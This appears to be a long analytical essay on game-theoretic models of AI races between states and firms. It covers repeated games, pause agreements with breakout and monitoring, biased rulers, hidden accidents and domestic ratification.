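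Protection from conquest can also let bad government survive. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, could concentrate on enriching himself partly because he did not need a strong army to defend the country's borders. The political scientist Barry Posen, whose work Mearsheimer summarizes, argues that states act strategically when seriously threatened, but that in safer times their militaries' habits lead them into poor policies. Because states rarely die, governments have room to be careful with AI, but foolish policies can also survive.

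### Whether states copy without dying

A defender of the selection argument can drop elimination and rely on imitation. A state that sees a rival succeed can adopt its methods within a few years. France survived its defeat by Prussia in 1871, but other European armies still copied Prussia's general staff and conscription system. Waltz's account allows for this, since he expects states that "conform to accepted and successful practices" to do better.

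Although imitation resolves the objection about speed, governments can copy only what they can see. They can easily see that a rival has a powerful new system, but they may never learn which tests the rival skipped or which accidents another state avoided by being careful.

Luck can make a dangerous shortcut look safe. If a shortcut has a 10% chance of causing an accident each time a state tries it, there is a 73% chance that three states can try it without an accident. A fourth government that sees those three successes may conclude that the precaution they skipped was unnecessary.

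An accident would teach other governments caution, but only if they heard about it and survived. Governments often hide their failures, and a large enough shared disaster would leave nobody to learn from it. So governments that learn only by watching each other's results will probably copy speed more readily than caution.

States can spread caution deliberately, as they did with the norm against conquest. Newly independent states put it into the founding documents of the Arab League and the Organization of African Unity. In 2022, Kenya's ambassador to the United Nations said that African countries had accepted their inherited borders because they "wanted something greater, forged in peace." Some governments follow the norm because they believe in it or gain from stability, and others because they fear punishment.

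The norm against conquest took decades and two world wars to establish, and the United States, then much stronger than its allies, regarded enforcing it as a key to global stability. Skipped safety tests are also much easier to hide than an invasion, so a norm of careful AI development would need inspections that the norm against conquest mostly doesn't need.

Enforcement can fail even when a violation is visible. Fazal thinks the weak response to Syria's use of chemical weapons in 2013 left it doubtful whether the taboo against them still held. A government deciding whether to copy another's restraint would also notice what happened to governments that abandoned theirs.

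### Whether regimes fall instead

Selection could also act on governments, which fall far more often than states die. A new government can reverse its predecessor's technology policy while the state survives. Foreign powers have removed governments without redrawing borders, as in Hungary and Cambodia, and elections and coups remove many more.

Frequent turnover alone does not produce strong selection. Suppose that reckless governments have a 20% chance of falling each year and careful ones a 21% chance, and that each new government copies one of the survivors. The reckless share would then take about 175 years to rise from 50% to 90%. If careful governments had a 30% chance of falling, the same rise would take about 16 years.

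The reply therefore depends on how much caution about technology affects a government's survival. Governments fall over recessions, scandals, lost wars and much else, and a change in AI safety policy would usually contribute little. Caution could bring down a government if it lost a race, but so could recklessness if it led to an accident at home. New governments also don't reliably resemble those that survive, since voters often choose the opposite of what they had. Leaders' own reasons for racing are separate from selection, because they can affect policy without anyone losing office.

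### Whether one technology changes everything

The last reply is that state death rates from the age of rifles and tanks are a poor guide to a world with superintelligence. If the winner of an AI race could easily conquer any rival, more states might die in a single race than have died since 1816. No historical average can rule this out, and the fall in state death after 1945 shows how quickly the rate can change.

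Conquest might also last longer than it used to. Fazal observes that few occupations have achieved their long-term political aims, and that invaders find it hard to predict how much resistance they will meet. This is speculation, but an occupier with very advanced AI might identify and suppress resistance more easily, in which case fewer conquered states would regain independence.

However, the selection argument would not apply to a single decisive race. The states in it would choose how careful to be before any of them died, so the deaths that followed could not explain those choices. Fear of conquest could explain them, and race models already represent that fear as enmity. A government that thinks defeat would end its state has a reason to cut safety even if no state has died for a century.

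The survivor would not necessarily be the most reckless state, either. In the basic model, the leader wins while keeping a higher level of safety than the laggard. Cutting safety helps a state beat an equally capable rival, but a large enough advantage in capability can outweigh the benefit of cutting safety.

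## One decisive race or a lasting rivalry

If a single AI race settles everything, states have no later round in which to punish a rival for cutting safety. If the rivalry continues through many advances, the threat of future racing can keep both states careful today. Outcomes are therefore often better in models of repeated competition than in one-shot games, as long as a state cannot win for good by cheating once.

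### How repetition sustains restraint

Suppose two states play the same prisoner's dilemma in every period, with invented payoffs. Each state gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and its rival gets 0. The discount factor is 0.9, so a payoff in the next period is worth nine-tenths of the same payoff now. A payoff of 1 in every period, forever, is then worth 10 today.

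If the states met only once, both would race. In the repeated game, each can instead play a grim trigger strategy, holding back until the other races and then racing forever. While both hold back, each gets 3 in every period, worth 30. A state that cheats gets 5 now and 1 in every later period, worth 14. Neither state gains by cheating, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium. The threat to race forever is also credible, because racing is the best reply to a rival that races.

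With these payoffs, the states can sustain restraint if the discount factor is at least 0.5. Below that, they care too little about the future for the punishment to deter them. Racing in every period is also an equilibrium at any discount factor, so repetition allows restraint but doesn't guarantee it.

### What breaks it

A known end date removes the threat of retaliation that could keep both states from racing. If both know that the twentieth period is the last, neither can punish the other afterward for cheating in that period, so both race. Because they will race in the twentieth period regardless, the threat of doing so cannot deter cheating in the nineteenth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Restraint can survive if the states don't know when the rivalry will end.

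Slow detection also weakens the threat. If a state that cheats can collect 5 in every period until its rival notices, restraint holds with a detection delay of six periods but not seven.

The most serious problem for AI is that cheating might win the rivalry outright. Suppose a state that cheats has a probability q of securing 5 in every period for ever, and otherwise faces mutual racing from the next period. A permanent win is worth 50 and a failed attempt is worth 14. Restraint holds only if

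50q + 14(1 − q) ≤ 30,

so q can be at most 4/9, or about 44%. More patience barely helps, because a patient state also puts more value on a permanent win. Even as the discount factor approaches 1, the limit on q rises only to a half.

The limit on q falls quickly as the prize grows. If a successful cheat gets 5 in the first period and 10 in every later one, restraint fails once q exceeds 20%. If it gets 20 in every later period, the limit is about 9%. A government that expects the winner to dominate the world may therefore abandon restraint even if it thinks a secret sprint would probably fail.

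Patience can also make an attack more likely. In Fearon's 1995 model of preventive war, a declining state that cares more about the future has more to lose from the worse terms it will face later.

### RAND's game over time

In a repeated version of the game by Abraham and colleagues, the two countries choose their pace every round, and there is a fixed chance that one of them builds AGI, which ends the game. The payoffs are then those of the one-shot game, including the shared cost of acceleration. If neither builds AGI, both collect an interim return from ordinary AI progress and play another round.

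Let h be the chance that AGI arrives in a given round. The interim returns are C for each country if both keep to the normal pace, D if both accelerate, and F for a country that accelerates alone. A, B and x have the same meaning as in the one-shot game: the values of being first and second, and a careful country's chance of being first against a rival that accelerates. With a grim trigger, restraint holds if

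shared cost + [(1 − h)/h] × (C − D) > h(0.5 − x)(A − B) + (1 − h)(F − D).

The left side is what a country loses by setting off a permanent race, and the right side is what it gains from accelerating alone for one round. The fraction (1 − h)/h is the expected number of rounds that end without AGI.

The earlier prisoner's dilemma had values of 100 and 20, a 30% chance for the careful country and a shared cost of 10. With added interim returns of 3 for mutual restraint, 1 for mutual acceleration and 5 for accelerating alone, restraint holds as long as the chance of AGI in each round is below about 61%. If the shared cost is only 2, the limit falls to 27%.

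Restraint depends on the rival's ability to respond. If each country had to choose one pace for the whole race, neither would hold back in this example, however distant AGI was. A country that cheated would keep its advantage until the end instead of for one round.

A government that expects AGI soon gives more weight to the prize and less to the interim returns. Abraham and colleagues conclude that a distant AGI favours cooperation if careful development yields higher returns in the meantime, but they don't assume that it does or doesn't. If faster development brings both countries better products and more growth, the interim return is larger when both race (D) than when both are careful (C), and a long wait makes restraint harder to sustain.

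The model also favors restraint by assuming that a country's chance of being first depends only on choices in the current round, so a secret sprint leaves no lasting lead. It also keeps h the same in every round, although the paper notes that accumulated research might raise it.

Repeated play does not always ease competition. Root finds that repeated play between the United States and China adds to the incentives to compete, as do "wonder weapons" and the option of a preemptive strike.

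### Pacing the frontier

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let a lead build up over time. At every moment, each of two firms chooses how fast its capabilities grow, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a full sprint). A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g, slower than a full sprint. Its rise represents progress in safety research or in society's readiness.

Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. The risk may grow with the distance above the threshold, and it continues during a pause until safety catches up. A firm's own progress at full speed increases its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress at full speed reduces them at rate β, where α is larger than β.

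The paper compares two patterns of behaviour. In one, both firms always race. In the other, called pacing, firms that are both at the safety threshold advance only as fast as safety does. If one firm is ahead, the other races to catch up, while the leader may wait.

Which of these patterns is an equilibrium depends on the danger of racing, which the paper summarizes as an "effective hazard":

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
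- Between that level and (1 − g)α, both patterns are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

Suppose a firm progressing at full speed raises its own profits at a continuous rate of 40% a year and lowers its rival's at a continuous rate of 20%. If the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold, the limits are as follows.

| Speed of safety progress | Racing only | Either | Pacing only |
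|---|---|---|---|
| **Half of full speed** | Hazard below 10% a year | 10% to 20% | Above 20% |
| **Nine-tenths of full speed** | Hazard below 2% a year | 2% to 4% | Above 4% |

In the top row, each firm's profits grow by 20% a year if both race and by 10% if both pace. If the hazard is below 10% a year, the faster growth is worth the danger for both firms. If the hazard is above 20%, a firm that is slightly ahead gains by slowing down, even if its rival never does. It gives up half of its 40% growth but keeps the frontier at a safe level until the rival catches up.

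Between the two limits, both firms would rather pace, but neither gains by slowing down alone. The loss from slowing down alone can be small. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that holds to the threshold until its rival catches up gets only about 1.5% less than one that races throughout.

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain because firms give up less growth by waiting for it. Making the technology itself less dangerous instead favours racing because it lowers the hazard, much as in the model by Stafford and colleagues. More patient firms are also more willing to pace if the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, since they care more about the dangers late in a race.

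Pacing can also come too late. If the frontier is already far above the safety threshold, a pause means years of lost growth while the danger continues, so even firms that follow the pacing strategy keep racing.

Fudenberg and Koh tentatively suggest extending their results to the United States and China, but doing so would change the payoffs. A government would presumably count harm to its population as well as lost profits, and they note that counting social losses would make pacing easier. But in their model, neither firm can win the race outright or conquer the other. A lead raises profits smoothly, and the firm that is behind can still respond. If a large enough lead let one state dominate the other, the state that was behind might be too late to carry out its threat to race in response.

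### Why hidden capabilities hurt

Developers often use a powerful model internally before they release it. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag before deployment, during which a firm's new capabilities stay hidden and affect neither profits nor risk. A firm that abandons pacing can then race for the length of the lag before its rival notices, and the lead it builds in that time is permanent.

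If the hazard is too low to sustain pacing without a lag, pacing also fails with one. If the hazard is above the upper limit, pacing survives any lag. Between those two levels, it survives only if the lag is short enough. With the values in the top row of the last table and future profits discounted at 30% a year, the paper's formula gives a maximum lag of about six months when the hazard is 11% a year, 13 months when it is 12%, and just over three years when it is 15%.

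Firms could therefore gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for example to an outside evaluator working inside the company. Rival states would have to agree on inspectors and admit them to programmes that each has reasons to keep secret. The result also conflicts with the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that knowing a rival's capability can be dangerous. The findings differ because Armstrong and colleagues use a one-shot model, in which information cannot help anyone enforce restraint.

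Better information has mixed effects in *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm that stops can never restart. If firms learn very slowly that a rival has stopped, racing until disaster can be an equilibrium, because a firm that stops first can't count on its rival to follow in time. If they learn quickly, both eventually stop, but each would prefer that the other stop first.

Trust matters too. In a version of the model where each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops, every equilibrium ends in disaster if trust is low. At intermediate levels of trust, the firms may either stop at once or race until disaster. Faster detection can then make matters worse before it makes them better, because a firm that expects to learn quickly that its rival has stopped is tempted to wait instead of stopping first.

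### An agreement with a clock

Restraint between states would probably need an agreement. Gan asks how long a pause could last if the leader and the follower both froze their AI capabilities while safety research continued. Either could secretly resume development, which Gan calls a breakout. The other would then have a limited time, the response window, to notice and restart its own programme.

The window shrinks during the pause because computing power keeps growing. Capabilities stay frozen, but a state that breaks out later has more chips for its secret programme and reaches the rival's level sooner. In the example, computing power doubles every six months and the follower starts six months behind. The follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that had just paused, because it learns less from the leader as the gap closes. Two years into the pause, it would need less than six months.

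Each state gets 2.5 from a pause that both respect and 1 from an open race. A breakout that the rival doesn't answer in time gives the cheat 3.2 and the rival 0.6. If inspectors expose the breakout in time, the rival restarts and both get 1. A state therefore complies if the chance of exposure in time is at least 32%. At that level, most breakouts would still succeed, but a state would expect to gain nothing by trying one.

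A shorter window requires more intensive monitoring to reach the same 32%. The pause raises each state's payoff by 1.5 before monitoring is counted, so a state rejects an agreement if monitoring would lower its payoff by more than 1.5.

| Month of the pause | Follower's time to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, per state |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 12.0 months | 0.86 |
| **12** | 8.6 months | 1.20 |
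| **18** | 7.1 months | 1.46 |
| **24** | 5.7 months | 1.80 |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when the window is 6.9 months. After that, monitoring could still deter a breakout, but neither state would pay for it. The agreement can therefore fail without either state gaining any visible capability.

The next table shows how the date moves when Gan changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Cooperation possible until |
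|---|---|
| **None** | Month 18.9 |
| **Both do the same safety research** | Month 25.5 |
| **Monitoring costs half as much** | Month 31.8 |
| **Monitoring costs twice as much** | Never possible |
| **Restarting takes two months** | Month 10.9 |
| **Computing power doubles every three months** | Month 10.9 |
| **Follower has as much computing power as the leader** | Never possible |

Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer, and therefore more valuable, without making a breakout more attractive. With monitoring at half the cost, the limit is month 31.8 because the pause is planned to end at month 36, and a breakout started after month 31.8 would not have time to succeed before development resumed.

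The last row is worrying for an agreement between close rivals. A follower with equal computing power that is six months behind would need only 4.4 months to catch up, which is too little time for an agreement to begin at the baseline cost of monitoring. At half that cost, an agreement could at least begin.

These dates depend on assumed inputs and are not forecasts. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring without evidence, and took the follower's lag and catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that the leader's breakout would always take 12 months. If that time also shrank as computing power grew, cooperation could end at month 12.4.

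The payoffs also assume a milder risk of disaster than the scenario does. If Gan uses the scenario's figures, an open race is so dangerous that the leader would rather let a breakout succeed than restart the race. The threat to restart is not credible until safety research has made a race more survivable, so cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If he assumes a much less dangerous technology, the pause is worth less and the agreement fails almost at once.

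Being overtaken also has to count as a serious loss in itself. In the scenario, a follower that broke out at the start of a 36-month pause would overtake the frozen leader, but the leader would still reach the final milestone first after restarting. If only the final milestone mattered, the follower's breakout would not be decisive. The direction of the effect seems most likely to hold under different inputs: the longer a pause freezes capability but not computing power, the less time each side has to respond.

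Gan models only one review period of the agreement. He suggests that repeated renewals could make cooperation easier because the states would have more future benefits to protect.

### Why a long future can delay agreement

When states place more value on the future, an agreement between them is easier to enforce but can be harder to reach. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) models two states that must first choose between two agreements and then keep the one they choose. Both prefer either agreement to none, but they disagree about which is better, so each holds out in the hope that the other will give in.

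Suppose cooperation produces a benefit worth 1 a year, and the states must split it 60–40 or 40–60. Until they agree, each loses 0.5 a year. If they don't settle immediately, the expected delay is

d / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − d]),

where d is the difference between the two agreements for one state (0.2 here), r is the rate at which the states discount the future, and c₁ and c₂ are their yearly losses without a deal. At a discount rate of 10%, the expected delay is about 1.1 years. At 5%, it is 2.2 years. If the choice is between 80–20 and 20–80, the delay at 5% is 8.6 years.

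A patient state holds out longer for a better deal because it will benefit from that deal for many years and loses almost nothing in comparison by waiting a little longer. In the enforcement stage, the same patience makes it less willing to cheat. Slow detection and a large immediate gain from cheating make it more willing, as in the other models.

Fearon adds that states have no reason to negotiate seriously over a deal they expect to collapse. Long arguments over terms may therefore mean that both sides think they could enforce an agreement. Fearon thinks the theory may explain the arms competition of the early Cold War better than theories that look only at enforcement.

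States negotiating an AI agreement would have plenty to bargain over, such as how much computing power each side may keep and whether the leader may preserve its lead. A short agreement would give each side less to gain by holding out, but also less future cooperation to lose by cheating, unless they expected to renew it. Delay might be especially harmful in AI because computing power would keep growing while governments negotiated, leaving them less time to respond to a breakout once the pause began.

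### How to tell one race from many

The size of the lead after each major advance would provide some evidence. If a laggard repeatedly catches up, a head start gained by cheating is unlikely to be permanent. If each advance helps the leader reach the next one sooner, q may be high. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers trail by six or seven months, but an estimate for one point in time is not enough to tell whether the gap is closing or growing.

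A rival that stays the same number of months behind can still fall further behind in capability, so a lead that looks harmless early in a race could be decisive near the end. In Gan's scenario, a leader at full speed takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the distance from automating AI engineering to surpassing human scientists, and about three months to cover the second half. A rival six months behind would therefore be less than halfway when the leader finished.

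Researchers could also measure how much a follower depends on the leader's work. In Gan's example, 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader, but that figure is calculated from an assumed lag and catch-up time, not measured. If the true share is high, a follower can stay close but will slow down when the leader pauses. A pause by one American company would be a poor test of this, because Chinese developers could still learn from its competitors.

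Diffusion could make second place attractive. Abraham and colleagues note that a country might gain more by adopting AGI another country had developed. They cite evidence that the United States may be concentrating on building the most advanced models while China concentrates on using them widely. If both expected to gain more from following, neither would have much reason to race.

It also matters whether important capabilities arrive one at a time. If AI transformed cyberattacks, weapons design and AI research in separate steps, and rivals adapted after each, governments would have several chances to respond to cheating. If a single breakthrough transformed all three, they might have none. Even if the rivalry has continued after every step so far, the next one could still end it.

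Many ordinary rounds might also lead up to one decisive race. In the RAND example with a shared cost of 10, restraint fails once the chance of AGI in a round is above 61%. If both governments expect the chance to rise past that level, they expect to race eventually, which weakens the threat of racing as a punishment in earlier rounds. But with a shared cost above 16, the one-shot game is a stag hunt, so restraint can be stable even in a final round.

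## Treating a state as a single decision-maker

Race models treat each state as one player with one set of preferences, which political scientists call the unitary-actor assumption. But a country's president, generals, legislators and AI companies want different things. A state that threatens to race forever if its rival cheats may also have a different government by the time it has to act on the threat.

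### What the assumption buys

Treating each state as a single decision-maker makes a race simple enough to solve. If two states each choose whether to race or hold back, there are four possible outcomes, and a modeller can find the equilibrium with a small table. If five groups inside each state chose separately, there would be 1,024 outcomes, and the modeller would have to know how much each of the ten groups valued every outcome.

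Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, calls it a "productive shorthand" to treat nations as rational individuals. He compares this to watching a chess game on a screen that shows only the moves. A viewer would assume one person was moving the pieces, even if several groups were each moving some of them.

A model that treats a state as a single decision-maker might predict the state's next move correctly even if the model is unrealistic. Threats to survival are a reason to expect this. Ministries that fight over budgets when the country is safe have more reason to cooperate when all of it could be conquered. Their interests should be closer still if the danger is a disaster that would kill everyone, because no official could escape it.

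Scott Sagan, who debated the spread of nuclear weapons with Waltz, argues that states may fail to act rationally even under strong pressure to do so. His reason, as The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?* summarizes it, is that "imperfect humans inside imperfect organizations" control the weapons. The pressure may be weaker in AI, where the danger of losing is uncertain and many small decisions about testing never reach a head of government.

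Allison studied the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which should suit the assumption of a single decision-maker well because a small group made decisions under the threat of nuclear war. He argues that explaining even this case requires attention to organizations' routines and to bargaining among officials. But Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, contends that the 1999 edition of Allison's book on the crisis does not explain it, which suggests that it is easier to show the assumption is incomplete than to replace it.

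### A ruler who bears only part of the cost

*Political Bias and War* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) replaces the state with the person or group who decides whether to go to war, such as a monarch, a president or the median voter. It defines political bias as this decision-maker's share of the gains from war divided by their share of the costs. A bias of 1 means the decision-maker weighs gains against costs as the whole country would.

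The same ratio can describe an AI race. In the earlier example, racing adds 4 units to a country's expected prize and 5 percentage points to the chance of a disaster. A ruler who enjoys the whole prize but bears only half the loss from a disaster has a bias of 2. The ruler might bear less because of private wealth or because a successor would take the blame. The table also includes a ruler who bears twice the national loss, for example because an accident would bring public disgrace.

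| Net gain from racing | Disaster costs 50 | Disaster costs 100 | Disaster costs 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nation as a whole** | 1.5 | −1 | −6 |
| **Ruler who bears half the cost** | 2.75 | 1.5 | −1 |
| **Ruler who bears double the cost** | −1 | −6 | −16 |

The nation does better to hold back if a disaster would cause a loss of more than 80. A ruler who bears half the loss holds back only if the total loss would exceed 160, so at a loss of 100 the ruler races even though the nation would do better to hold back.

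A large enough bias can also make it impossible to prevent war through a bargain. Suppose two countries each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning a war. War costs each country 10, and the winner takes 40 from the loser. Each country expects to gain 20 and lose 30, including the cost of war, so neither benefits from fighting. A ruler with a bias of 2 counts gains double, values the expected gain at 40, and wants to fight. The other country expects to lose 10 from war, so it can prevent the war by paying the ruler's country between 5 and 10, which the ruler also counts double. If the ruler's bias is above 3, no payment satisfies both sides.

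Jackson and Morelli prove that if countries can make transfers and enforce the deal, two unbiased decision-makers can always find a payment that prevents war. Bias is therefore a cause of war separate from the hidden information and broken promises in Fearon's theory. It could also defeat a pact in which a leading state shares technology with a laggard, if the laggard's ruler gained enough personally from racing.

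A country may even want a biased leader. In Jackson and Morelli's model, when transfers are possible, at least one country chooses a biased leader because a more aggressive negotiator can extract larger payments. *Bargaining with a biased autocrat* extends the model to long-lived leaders and finds that a country that can choose its leader always picks one biased towards war. Choosing a hawkish leader could therefore be a deliberate bargaining tactic, but it is dangerous if the rival refuses to pay.

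### Gambling to stay in office

A ruler who expects to lose office may take risks that the country would reject. In Downs and Rocke's *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (1994), the public knows less than the ruler and cannot easily tell whether a foreign intervention was wise when it began, so it has to judge by the result. The threat of removal discourages reckless wars, but it also gives a losing ruler a reason to continue a war that a well-informed public would end.

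Suppose a country that is behind in an AI race has a 10% chance of winning if it is careful and a 25% chance if it rushes, but rushing also brings a 20% chance of disaster. If the country values winning at 100, losing safely at 50 and a disaster at 0, care is better for it, with an expected value of 55 against 52.5 for rushing. But if its ruler cares only about keeping office and can do so only by winning, rushing is better for the ruler because it raises the chance of keeping office from 10% to 25%. Defeat and disaster are equally bad for this ruler, whose enmity is therefore 1, while the country's is 0.5.

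Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, show that a ruler may gamble even if the public knows everything. In their model, a ruler stays in office with the support of more than half of a group of n people, and each person is more likely to give support after a better outcome. If s is the probability that each supports the ruler, the ruler's chance of surviving is approximately

Φ[√n × (s − 0.5)],

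where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the bracketed number into a probability. With 100 people, support at 40% gives the ruler a 16% chance of survival. A gamble that is equally likely to move support to 30% or 50% raises that chance to 26%. At 60% support, the ruler has an 84% chance, and a gamble between 50% and 70% would lower it to 74%. Insecure rulers therefore gamble and secure ones avoid risk, whatever their temperament.

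The case study is Germany's decision to launch unrestricted submarine warfare during the First World War. German leaders knew it would probably bring the United States into the war, but by the end of 1916 they were desperate for a peace they could present as good enough. One case cannot show how common such gambles are. In an AI race, the same mechanism would make a state that was behind more dangerous if its government was also in trouble at home, while a secure government with a comfortable lead might be more careful than the basic model predicts.

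### Agencies, routines and hidden accidents

Some actions that look like national choices result from routine. Allison describes large organizations that follow standard procedures and officials who bargain for influence. In his chess example, a rook might help its own side lose a knight so that the rook becomes the main guardian of the palace. An armed service could similarly favour a programme that enlarges its role, even if the programme makes the country less safe.

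Some of a state's speed in a race is not a response to its rival. An agency may keep building under an old budget after the government has decided to slow down, and a rival that assumes a single decision-maker will take this for cheating. Suppose two states keep a pact because any breach would lead to permanent racing, and in each state there is a 2% chance a year that some agency breaks the pact without the government's approval. The chance that the pact survives 20 years is about 45%. A pact that allowed for mistakes would last longer, but it would also make deliberate cheating easier.

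Organizations may also conceal how dangerous their work is. In *The limits of safety*, Sagan used formerly classified archives to study American nuclear operations. He found that nuclear-armed bombers had strayed into the Russian warning net and that Air Force officers had tampered with missiles so they could launch them without orders. B-52s had also crashed with thermonuclear weapons aboard, and the official histories left out those crashes.

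*Limits of safety*, a conference paper on the same subject, lists three causes of such failures. Extra safety devices in a complex system can share a hidden weakness, one failure in a tightly connected system can quickly cause others, and the staff's own interests limit what they learn from accidents. Sagan did not blame incompetence, and concluded that the organizations had done better than anyone "should have reasonably expected" (quoted in Milan, *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*).

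Concealing risk from a government can have the same effect as a biased ruler. In the example where racing adds 5 points of risk and a disaster causes a loss of 100, suppose the laboratories report only half of their near-accidents and the government concludes that racing adds 2.5 points. Even a ruler who fully shares the nation's interests will then race. If the ruler also bears only half the loss, a disaster would have to cause a loss of more than 320 to deter racing, four times the loss that should deter the nation.

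### When domestic politics favours caution

The same bias can also make leaders too cautious. Jackson and Morelli give the example of a politician who overweights the costs of war because he fears losing office after a defeat. A public that punishes accidents could similarly make a ruler too cautious about AI. Downs and Rocke analyse how a public can deter passivity in rulers as well as aggression. Military officers also have a professional reason to distrust a weapon that may fail in battle or harm their own troops. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do, but these pressures can exist under either kind of government.

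Whether a state deploys a risky system depends heavily on who has to agree. Suppose a president, a legislature and a military command each have an independent 70% chance of favouring deployment. If all three must approve, the chance of deployment is 34%. If any one of them can deploy the system alone, the chance is 97%. A legislature that can block funding therefore makes deployment less likely, while a second agency with its own programme makes it more likely. The power to block can also stop a treaty, so it doesn't always make a race safer.

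Caution has the most effect in the country that is behind. In the basic model with a known lead of 0.2, the chance of disaster is 60% if the trailing country's enmity is 0.5. If that country's ruler suffers half the harm from a disaster, enmity doubles to 1 and the chance rises to 80%. If the ruler suffers double the harm, enmity falls to 0.25 and the chance falls to 20%. The leading country's enmity has no effect in this model. When neither side knows who is ahead, caution in either country can reduce the risk.

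### Role-played races with separate firms and governments

Exercises can show how people behave when they play one part of a state instead of the whole. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Separate teams play governments and technology companies, usually the United States, China and firms such as Microsoft or Tencent. Teams divide their research effort between AI capabilities and safety, choose policies and may keep their actions secret.

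Players often regrouped along national lines. The Chinese government and its company effectively acted as one, and their players spent most turns at the same table without being told to. American companies also tended to align with the US government, but they acted without its knowledge much more often. Companies worked hard to convince governments that safety mattered, then neglected it themselves near the end. The facilitators judged that players portrayed the companies as less responsible than either government.

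No team delayed its final deployment because of an immediate safety concern, even though the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Some games included an earlier pause, which often led to better outcomes. In the few games with an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, at least one party usually broke it. In quite a few games, the bloc that was behind attacked the one in front.

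In these games, American elections often disrupted agreements, especially when a Republican replaced a Democrat, while the Chinese team usually followed a steadier policy. But the rules created part of this contrast by scheduling an American election every four years of game time. Most players were European or North American, and the facilitators noticed that many were less comfortable playing Chinese roles. The Chinese team's steadiness may therefore reflect Western expectations of China more than how the Chinese government would behave.

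The method has other weaknesses. The three facilitators also designed the game and wrote the paper, and written records exist for only 17 of the 43 games. Many participants already worked on AI or were training to do so. Gruetzemacher and colleagues did not run a comparison in which each country was a single team, so the games suggest ways a state can split but can't measure how much the split changes a race.

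### Who decides in Washington and Beijing

Recent models of the two countries, including those by Root and Gan in 2026, still treat each country as a single player. People often make the same simplification in public debate. They may take Johnson's opposition to a moratorium as America's position, and Gao Wen's statement that development is paramount as China's, although neither man can order his country to race or pause. Johnson leads one chamber of Congress, and Gao sits on an advisory committee.

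Authority over AI policy is divided in both the United States and China. An American president can change policy quickly, as Donald Trump did in January 2025 when he revoked Joe Biden's main executive order on AI, but Congress controls funding and can pass binding laws. In China, the Communist Party's leadership sets the direction, while several ministries write and enforce the rules. Seven agencies jointly issued the country's 2023 regulations on generative AI. Central control may make it easier for Beijing to settle disputes within the government, but it does not eliminate them.

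The two political systems may also give leaders different time horizons. An American president can be elected only twice and may be out of office before a disaster occurs. China abolished presidential term limits in 2018, so its ruler could expect to face more of the later consequences. That ruler might also stay in power long enough to collect more of the prize, so it is unclear which system produces more caution.

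Elections need not make an agreement impossible. In the repeated game from the previous section, a state gets 3 a year from mutual restraint, 1 from mutual racing and 5 from cheating alone, and it values next year's payoff at nine-tenths of this year's. Suppose that every four years a new American president has an even chance of openly withdrawing, after which both countries start racing. In the year before an election, when the pact is most fragile, keeping it is still worth about 16.6 to each country, compared with 14 from cheating. A change of ruler in China could also end a pact, but such changes have no fixed date.

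Sagan's evidence of concealed accidents comes from the United States, which had a free press and congressional oversight. It gives no reason to think that Chinese organizations report accidents more honestly, and outsiders would find it harder to check whether they do. Neither government can therefore safely assume that its own laboratories report everything to it.

Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre distinguish five AI races between the United States and China, as Kreps and colleagues note in their 2025 edited volume. Different parts of each government could therefore compete in different races, with different ideas of winning. In the same volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies to enforce standards that separate military from civilian AI. Companies would be members in their own right because neither government builds most of its country's advanced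 AI.

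## Racing abroad while regulating firms at home

A government that promises a rival state that it will slow AI development also has to slow its own firms, so it bargains with a foreign government and domestic groups at the same time. Rules that would make AI safer in a country with no rivals can have different effects when a foreign competitor keeps racing. Companies can also cite that competitor as a reason to have no rules.

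### Deals that have to pass at home

In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, Putnam (1988) calls this kind of bargaining a two-level game. Negotiators look for a deal with a foreign government, and domestic groups then decide whether to ratify it. Ratification, as Putnam uses the term, can be formal, such as a vote in the US Senate, or informal, as when ministries and companies decide whether to cooperate. He calls the set of all deals that would get enough support at home a "win-set". Two governments can reach a lasting agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

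Suppose the United States and China negotiate a limit on AI speed, and the main dispute is how much of its lead America may keep. American groups would accept a lead of four months or more, and Chinese groups would accept a lead of eight months or less, so any lead from four to eight months would pass in both countries. If Congress then refuses to accept less than seven months, the American negotiator can credibly hold out for seven or eight. A small win-set, the range of deals a country's domestic groups would accept, helps its negotiator as long as it still overlaps with the other side's. If Congress insists on nine months, no deal is possible, even if both heads of government want one.

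Each negotiator therefore has a reason to exaggerate how hard it is to satisfy people at home. If both exaggerate, talks can fail even though an acceptable deal exists. A government may also sign a deal and then fail to get it ratified, which Putnam calls involuntary defection. Before the Falklands War, British and Argentine negotiators reached several tentative agreements, but domestic opposition in one country or the other blocked them. A company that kept racing could likewise break an AI pact against its government's wishes.

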